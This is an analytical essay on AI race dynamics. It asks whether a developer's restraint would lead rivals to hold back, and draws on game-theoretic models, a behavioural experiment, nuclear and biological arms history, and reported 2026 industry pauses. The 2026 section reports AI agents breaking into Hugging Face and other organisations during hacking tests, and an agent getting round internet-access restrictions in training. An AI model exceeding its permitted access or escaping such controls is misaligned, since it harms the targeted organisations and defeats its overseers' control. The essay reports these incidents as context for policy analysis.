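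Lawford-Smith reaches a similar practical conclusion without accepting that loose groups have obligations. She thinks individuals should become more responsive to one another, so that they can coordinate when needed, and should form organisations that can act for them. For rival developers, this could mean agreeing in advance on a body that could order all of them to stop. One willing developer can't create such a body if the rest refuse. Lawford-Smith describes a similar situation in which you find a broken-down car that takes three people to push, but your two friends dislike the driver and have gone to sit further down the road. You don't have to push the car alone, but you should push if they come back. A developer is more like one of the friends when it says it would stop if the others did, but works to prevent any body that could stop them all.

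## Estimate how others would respond to restraint

A developer that would stop if its rivals did still has to decide what to do this year. According to actualism, it should compare what would happen if it held back with what would happen if it built, so it needs to predict what its rivals would do in each case. The forecast "they will build" usually covers only what they would do if the developer built too. Even if that forecast is accurate, it can leave open what they would do if the developer held back.

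### Two conditional predictions

A rival might build risky AI regardless of what the developer does, as the developers' defence assumes. It might be building only because it fears falling behind, and might stop if the developer stopped. Or it might speed up to take advantage of the developer's absence, as Holden Karnofsky expects some companies to do if one developer pauses alone. A determined rival and a frightened one look the same while the developer keeps building, so a company that has spent years watching its competitors build at full speed has learned little about what they would do if it slowed down.

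How rivals would respond also depends on how the developer holds back. A rival can't respond to a pause it doesn't know about, and it may not believe one it can't check. Rivals are more likely to join if the company announces that it will stop for as long as its main competitors do, and offers to let their inspectors in. So a company that says restraint would fail has to show that even the most promising kind would fail.

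A leader's restraint may also slow rivals that don't want to stop. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that companies behind the frontier can catch up by training their models on a leader's outputs or by stealing its model. They use this to argue that a lead is hard to keep. But it also means that if the leader stopped producing better models, its followers would have less to copy.

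### How sure the developer has to be

In the two-developer example, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if neither builds, 14% if only the rival does, 8% if only the careful developer does, and 10% if both do. Let *p* now be the chance that the rival holds back if the careful developer holds back, and *q* the chance that the rival holds back if the careful developer builds. The risk from holding back is

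*p* × 2% + (1 − *p*) × 14% = 14% − 12% × *p*

and the risk from building is

*q* × 8% + (1 − *q*) × 10% = 10% − 2% × *q*

Holding back is therefore safer when

*p* > 1/3 + *q*/6

Suppose the rival is certain to build if the careful developer does, so that *q* is zero. A developer that builds is then correct to predict that "they will build". But if there is a 40% chance that the rival would hold back if the developer did, the risk is 9.2% if the developer holds back and 10% if it builds. Building would therefore make the world less safe, even though the prediction is correct.

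The value of *q* has a small effect because the rival's restraint removes only two percentage points of risk if the careful developer builds, compared with twelve if the careful developer holds back. If the rival ignores the careful developer, *p* and *q* are equal, and building is safer when the rival is more than 60% likely to build, as before.

The threshold depends much more on how dangerous the rival would be if it built alone:

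| Risk if the rival builds alone | *p* must exceed, if *q* is 0 | *p* must exceed, if *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11% | 22% |
| 14% | 33% | 42% |
| 30% | 71% | 75% |

Two people can agree that a rival is 50% likely to join a pause but disagree about whether a careful developer should pause, because one thinks the rival is reckless and the other thinks it is only slightly less careful than that developer. If the rival would build either way but would create less than a 10% risk on its own, the careful developer would only add to the danger by building too.

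The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI. Someone who thinks a delay would lead to deaths, for example by postponing cures for diseases, can add that harm to the risk of holding back. Each percentage point added this way raises the threshold for *p* by about eight points. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the rival would build later. If the careful developer's restraint gave everyone more time for safety research, and this reduced the risk from the rival building alone from 14% to 12%, the threshold would fall from 33% to 20%.

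It also assumes a single rival. If each of five rivals had an independent 80% chance of joining a pause, the chance that all five would join would be only about 33%. But real competitors wouldn't decide independently. A law or an agreement could stop all of them at once, and if one company then resumed, the rest might follow.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

When each developer builds only because it expects the other to, their plans help make both predictions true. In the version of the example with two equally careful developers, building was the safer choice only if the other was more than 75% likely to build. If each thinks the other is 80% likely to build, both build and the risk is 10%. If each thinks the other is 70% likely to build, both hold back and the risk is 2%. This difference in risk can arise even if the more pessimistic developers have no extra information.

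A developer can't escape this just by privately becoming more hopeful. If its rival still expects it to build, the rival will build, and the developer will be holding back alone. It has to change what the rival expects before the rival commits. A company that argues in public that others will build whatever happens reinforces its rivals' expectations, because it is also telling them that it intends to build.

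Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have the same worry about states. A country that races to build advanced AI may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid being dominated. It may also lead the opponent to conclude, wrongly, that the two countries could never both refrain from racing. If a race follows, people who called it inevitable will cite it as proof, although their policy helped start it.

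### What race models assume

Researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races. A developer can't use them to find *p* and *q*, but can use them to see which assumptions make restraint spread and which make it pointless.

The best-known early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each company has a capability *c*, which is how quickly it could develop transformative AI without any precautions. Each company then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. The company with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. A disaster leaves every company with nothing.

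Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.6. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.6, so the leader must keep its own safety level below 0.3 to win. If the rival chooses a safety level of 0.4, the leader can go up to almost 0.7 and still win. So the more careful one company is, the less reason the other has to cut corners. This supports the idea that rivals respond to restraint. However, no company in the model can decline to compete, so the model applies to building carefully, not to holding back.

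Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into rounds. Safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones, who may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Conditionally safe developers start out safe, then copy what the other developer did in the previous round. The researchers simulate a hundred developers who tend to imitate the more successful ones, and calculate which strategies take over.

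Their most striking result concerns short races for a large prize. Let *v* be the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one, and *r* the probability of a setback if it is always unsafe. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but *v* times as fast and with only a 1 − *r* chance of keeping it. So developers do better if everyone is safe when

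*r* > 1 − 1/*v*

But that isn't enough for safety to spread. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one and half when it meets another unsafe one. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one and half against another safe one. Before allowing for speed and setbacks, being unsafe therefore pays three times as much in total, so safety spreads only when

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

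If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback lies between them, all the developers would do better if everyone was safe, but unsafe development takes over. Adding conditionally safe developers doesn't help, because a developer that is careful in the first round never catches up with an unsafe one. When the prize is distant, safe and conditionally safe developers do much better. This suggests rivals may be more willing to match restraint before they think the prize is within reach. Adding teams widens the range of risks in which unsafe development takes over against everyone's interests.

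The model counts only the developers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues report that their main results for short races also hold if competitors share the setbacks, but this still leaves out people outside the race. They say that unsafe development is best for "social welfare" when the risk is below 33%, where "social welfare" means the racers' average payoff. A government could not accept that conclusion about a technology that might kill its citizens. The model also assumes a large population of developers who imitate each other, which poorly describes a few companies that can talk to each other.

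In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second makes players race no matter how large the catastrophe is, even though it would hit all of them. This can happen, for example, if each player thinks that the other would deploy the same system at the same risk. Each then expects the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it deploys, so only the prize affects its choice. But this reasoning assumes that the other player would deploy anyway.

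Models can also support the opposite conclusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A developer that cites a race model therefore has to defend its assumptions about how rivals respond.

### The case for racing

The fullest arguments for racing concern countries, usually the United States and China, and their self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, trace the case for it to four assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task:

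1. It is possible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controlled AGI while its competitors did not would have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.
3. Every other country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing or is likely to.

They add three supporting arguments. AGI could bring enormous benefits, which are better sooner than later. Safety researchers may need advanced systems both to study and to help with their research. AI may at some point speed up AI research itself, which would quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

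Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous and argued that this was a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could give up part of its lead to work on safety at the most dangerous stage, when AI was accelerating its own development. It could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

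On this view, the risk in the two-developer example is very high if the rival builds alone, because it includes the risk of lasting totalitarian rule. The view also implies that *q* may be high, because a rival that has fallen far enough behind will accept the leader's terms. Critics of racing think that *q* is low because racing provokes the rival, and that *p* is higher than racers assume.

### Four payoff tables

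Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop their reply through four payoff tables for two countries. Each row of the table below represents one of them, and higher numbers are better for the country concerned. The last column, added here, gives a threshold probability. Refraining has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other country would refrain in return is above this threshold, assuming that the other country is certain to race if one races oneself.

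| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Refraining alone | Both race | Chance of restraint in return must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 20% |

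The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a country a better outcome whether the other country refrains (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). This settles the matter only if the other country's choice doesn't depend on one's own. If restraint were more than 67% likely to bring restraint in return, a selfish country would do better to refrain even here.

To justify the lower payoff when both race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

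- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- People use obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another wears society down until it collapses.
- People hand over power to AI bit by bit because of competition.

Learning how to make AI do what its developers intend would directly remove only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time. Racing also hurts technical research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Detecting that a system is dangerous is also of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping it.

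They lower the payoff for racing alone because a lead might not bring domination. A rival only slightly behind could copy or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres. Very rapid progress might widen the lead, but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint because countries that cooperated could share safety research, agree on rules and check each other's compliance. The result is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to refrain if the other does.

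They describe racing as no longer dominant from the third table on. But in that table, a country that takes its rival's choice as fixed still does no worse by racing if the rival refrains, and does better by racing if the rival races. So their argument depends heavily on the gains from cooperation in the last row. They also ask readers not to attach much weight to the numbers beyond their order, so the percentages in the last column are only illustrations.

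Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly deny that anyone is in a position to be certain that an opponent will race no matter what. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, in which case refraining alone might be better than both racing. They also don't claim that a country must refrain even if its restraint would change nothing, so their argument is compatible with actualism.

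### Is the other country racing?

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that an AGI race was under way. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models openly. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing. They didn't see the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons, and they noted that the American government had let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

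They warn that a race would carry three risks for the United States. It might lose the race. It might also provoke a war, because a country that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance has a motive to strike first, and because faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. And both countries might lose control of the AI they built. China may not be racing now, but they think it could feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is on.

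Two of the three authors also wrote the 2025 paper, so this is not independent support for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as having one's decisions driven by the goal of reaching AGI first. A country could refrain from racing in this sense and still build dangerous systems at a steady pace. A critic of the developers needs to show that Chinese companies would hold back if American ones did, and evidence that China isn't racing does little to show this. It does suggest that Chinese companies might be slow to exploit an American pause, which would leave more time to negotiate.

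### How a defender of racing could answer

Rendall and colleagues have several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. China might start a war before the United States reached superintelligence. An American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. The plan also requires the American government to use its lead for safety, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

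Aschenbrenner wrote before either paper appeared, but his argument suggests an answer. Critics compare a race with successful cooperation, which may not be possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves accept that if countries can't agree to cooperate, and AGI would bring decisive power, racing looks like one of the few ways left to protect a country's security. A defender could add that six months of safety research later, on systems about to become dangerous, may be better than two years now on weaker ones, and that a country that has given up its lead won't have those six months.

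This is a serious answer, but the lead has to be large enough to let the leader slow down, and Dario Amodei estimates the American lead at only about six to twelve months. The leader also has to be willing to slow down. If it would find a reason to keep going whenever its rival was close, the lead would not improve safety.

The answer also treats the rival's willingness to cooperate as fixed, although a country can influence it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend agreements with inspections and penalties, which would make cheating harder and restraint less frightening for both sides. They are less sure about deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. This could hold back a determined rival for a while, but it might escalate to missile strikes. It would also stop working once better algorithms and chips let a country do without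 large, easily found data centres.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a competitor in a game similar to the 2019 model, which Han co-wrote. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338.

The researchers paired the participants at random and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead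 at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With unsafe development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds in the 2019 model are about 33% and 78%. The model therefore suggests mostly unsafe play at 60% and mostly safe play at 90%, although the two games differ in some details.

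This didn't happen. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The data did not support the researchers' preregistered prediction that the higher risk would make people play more safely. People's general attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, didn't predict how they played either. The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This difference may partly reflect who took part, since 69% of this group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group. It was not statistically significant in the analyses that allowed for nationality, age and sex.

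The findings about competition come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. The clearest finding is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In a simple analysis, the opponent's choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. A fuller analysis gives 1.9 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were roughly level in the race. The type of model the researchers had registered in advance also allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. It gives only about 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

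The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the simple version, players who were further ahead were slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe, though this could easily be chance. In the fullest version, each extra step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant without the players' first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations and don't show that one round's choice caused the next.

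A developer can't estimate *p* or *q* from these results. The players couldn't stop, negotiate or inspect each other, and only the player who took a risk could suffer from it. They were individuals playing for a few pounds over about twenty minutes, while a company or a state decides through boards, laws and ministries over months or years. At most, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that competitors ignore each other's choices, so it is risky to assume that *p* and *q* are equal. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments should include binding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns. Such experiments would be closer to the developer's problem, because people could respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves.

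## Check the prediction against past cases and the record of 2026

Governments have often built weapons because they predicted that a rival would, and historians can now compare some of those predictions with what the rival was doing. The AI industry has a much shorter record, but several developers held back in some way in 2026, and their competitors' reactions give some evidence about whether restraint spreads.

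### The German bomb

In 1939, physicists in Britain and the United States feared, with good reason, that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. Two chemists in Berlin had recently discovered nuclear fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. This fear was a major reason for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

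Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the scientists then did little more than reactor research. The Allies got firm evidence of this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The prediction was reasonable in 1939, but it had been out of date for about two years before the Allies could show it.

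Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, but almost nobody else did. Rotblat later recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

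A developer that says it is building only because of a reckless rival should therefore be able to say what evidence would make it stop and who is looking for that evidence. It should also consider who else might benefit from its work. The Germans knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, so it neither provoked nor deterred them, but Soviet spies obtained its designs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of an American one.

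### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number of operational missiles at about four.

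The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry *could* produce, but many politicians treated them as a forecast of what it *would* produce. Like possibilists about others, believers in the missile gap reasoned from what a rival could do, but they considered the worst it could do rather than the best. They also relied on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages and had good reason to exaggerate. A company's boasts to investors about its next model are equally poor evidence for its competitors.

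John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he sped up the production of American missiles. By 1967 the United States had a thousand Minuteman missiles alone. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one, which means that American fear of a large Soviet missile force had helped to produce it.

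### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. During the talks the Soviets prepared a long series of tests, and in September 1961 they resumed testing. The series included the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. So when Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as other states did too, sceptics had good reason to predict that the Soviets would exploit the pause.

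They were wrong this time. On 5 August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Soviet Union never deliberately tested there again. Kennedy's halt may not have made much difference, because Khrushchev had already agreed to the talks that produced the treaty. The restraint was also unusually easy to match, because both superpowers had just finished large series of tests, could continue underground, and could detect each other's atmospheric explosions from thousands of miles away. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

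### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He did not need to predict that the Soviet Union would follow, because his advisers thought that the weapons had little military value, that America's nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack, and that American research might teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But when the two countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, the Americans accepted it without inspections because the weapons seemed useless and they saw little reason for the Soviets to cheat.

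The Soviet Union responded by secretly expanding its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who defected that year, said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. Inspections might have corrected both the Americans' mistaken trust in the Soviets and the Soviets' mistaken distrust of the Americans.

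The mistake harmed the United States less than one might expect. The country still had its nuclear deterrent, and the Soviets never attacked it with these weapons. In terms of the two-developer example, a rival building alone was probably no more dangerous than both developers building. Anyone who uses this case to argue that AI developers should not hold back has to show that the danger from a lone rival would be greater this time.

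### Why these cases give no base rate

The fears about Germany, the missile gap and Soviet conduct after 1963 were too pessimistic, while the trust in the biological weapons treaty was too optimistic. This three-to-one split is not a reliable estimate of how often such fears are wrong. These cases are well known because somebody made an instructive error, and correct predictions attract less attention. Three of the four also involve the same two countries over about fifteen years. The count is also arbitrary, since treating the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a separate case would add another example of misplaced trust.

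A real base rate would require a list of every time a state or company considered holding back, compiled without regard to the outcome. Even with that list, a developer would have only half of what it needs to know, because each case shows only how the rival responded to the choice actually made. For example, nobody knows how large the Soviet biological programme would have been if Nixon had kept the American one.

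The cases are more useful for showing what made a prediction easy or hard to check. American satellites could count missile launchers, and both sides could detect nuclear explosions, but neither could see inside the other's laboratories. AI development is somewhere in between. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a company is training in them or how carefully.

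### Pauses after incidents in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

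OpenAI stopped again in September after an incident, though reports differ on which one. The Press Trust of India reported that the company announced a pause in most other work with its most capable models after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites.

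These pauses show that leading developers *could* stop for at least a few weeks, which the argument about rivals' abilities requires. They are poor evidence about whether developers *would* stop in response to each other. OpenAI paused because it could not trust its own systems, and it would have had the same reason without competitors. OpenAI's pause may have influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic's own incidents explain its conduct just as well.

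Other developers kept releasing models in the meantime. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an experimental one on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its own pause. But companies train a model well before they release it, so releases during a rival's pause are weak evidence of how anyone responded to the pause. New or postponed training runs would be better evidence, but companies rarely disclose them.

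### Amodei's offer

Proposals for shared restraint are better evidence than a developer's decision to stop after an accident, because that decision doesn't offer its rivals anything. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

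Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now he thinks that an extra year or two, spent on making AI safe, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
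2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, whatever its competitors did. This was a shrewd place to start, because evaluators make promises about speed easier to verify, and the main weakness of the biological weapons treaty was that it had no such check. But Anthropic conceded fairly little, because a company can let evaluators in and still develop AI as fast as before.

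Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the industry needed to pace itself and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

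Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, resisted the idea of a joint agreement, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. Meta had delayed it without such an agreement. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more alarmed but did not commit Meta to anything. He wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" if people were to keep control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

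### Whether the companies kept the pledge

Altman's promise to admit evaluators is the best test so far of whether a rival will match an offer, because it can be compared with what OpenAI later did. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They have office space, company computers and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design.

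OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise. The terms are narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their access as "scoped".
- Transluce, which investigates how models behave, has a pilot of only six weeks, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
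- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Critics quickly noticed the difference. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other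 employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and some of their rights. Apollo, for example, can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI linked the programme to a different promise it had made to the White House.

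On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. So OpenAI might have let some evaluators in even if Anthropic had never offered to do so. Altman's quick reply suggests that the offer mattered, but it is hard to say how much.

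A developer could reasonably infer from this that competitors will sometimes match restraint that is popular and requires little sacrifice, partly and after a delay, but not that they would match restraint that requires a large one. The evaluators might still make later promises easier to trust. METR now has people inside both companies and could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping an agreement to slow down. But its work at OpenAI is limited to one training run for now, so it could not rule out that the company was speeding up elsewhere.

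### Anthropic's delay and its rivals

Anthropic's delay of its next model from November to January is closer to a real test. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident caused the delay, that smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is still inadequate in January. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, a sacrifice that a mere promise does not involve.

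But rivals had little chance to respond, because Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November, when the training should already have begun. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of his proposals, contrasts Anthropic's restraint with Google's conduct, reporting that Google released four of its Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Google released all four before it could have read about the delay, so the releases don't show that it refused to match Anthropic. They do suggest that Google did not take the September essay as a reason to stop releasing models, although Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, had supported the essay. But Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, since by "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training or technical progress.

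A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. A shared limit might eventually matter more than a six-week delay. But the proposal concerns what the industry should do later, so it gives other developers less information than a postponed training run would.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The period may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of models separated the start of full self-improvement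 from a dangerous level of capability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the extra year or two that he thinks would make a large difference, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

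Amodei has another reason to expect others to follow. He writes in his second essay that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times, an effect he calls a "race to the top". His evidence is his own impression, and it concerns practices that help a company recruit. A long pause might instead drive away researchers who want to work on the most advanced models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic leads this race by building ever more powerful AI, which encourages competitors to copy its speed along with its precautions.

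A developer's promise to stop for as long as its main competitors do would be the measure most likely to spread, but none of these measures took that form. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric testing roughly did. Anthropic's delay depends on its own progress with security, and its waiting period is an experiment that it adopted alone. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". So the events of 2026 do not show how likely a rival would be to join a serious pause, and a developer that claims to know its rivals would refuse is going beyond the evidence.

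### The United States and China

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reading is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep a slowdown from letting China overtake the United States. He also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which describes both positions.

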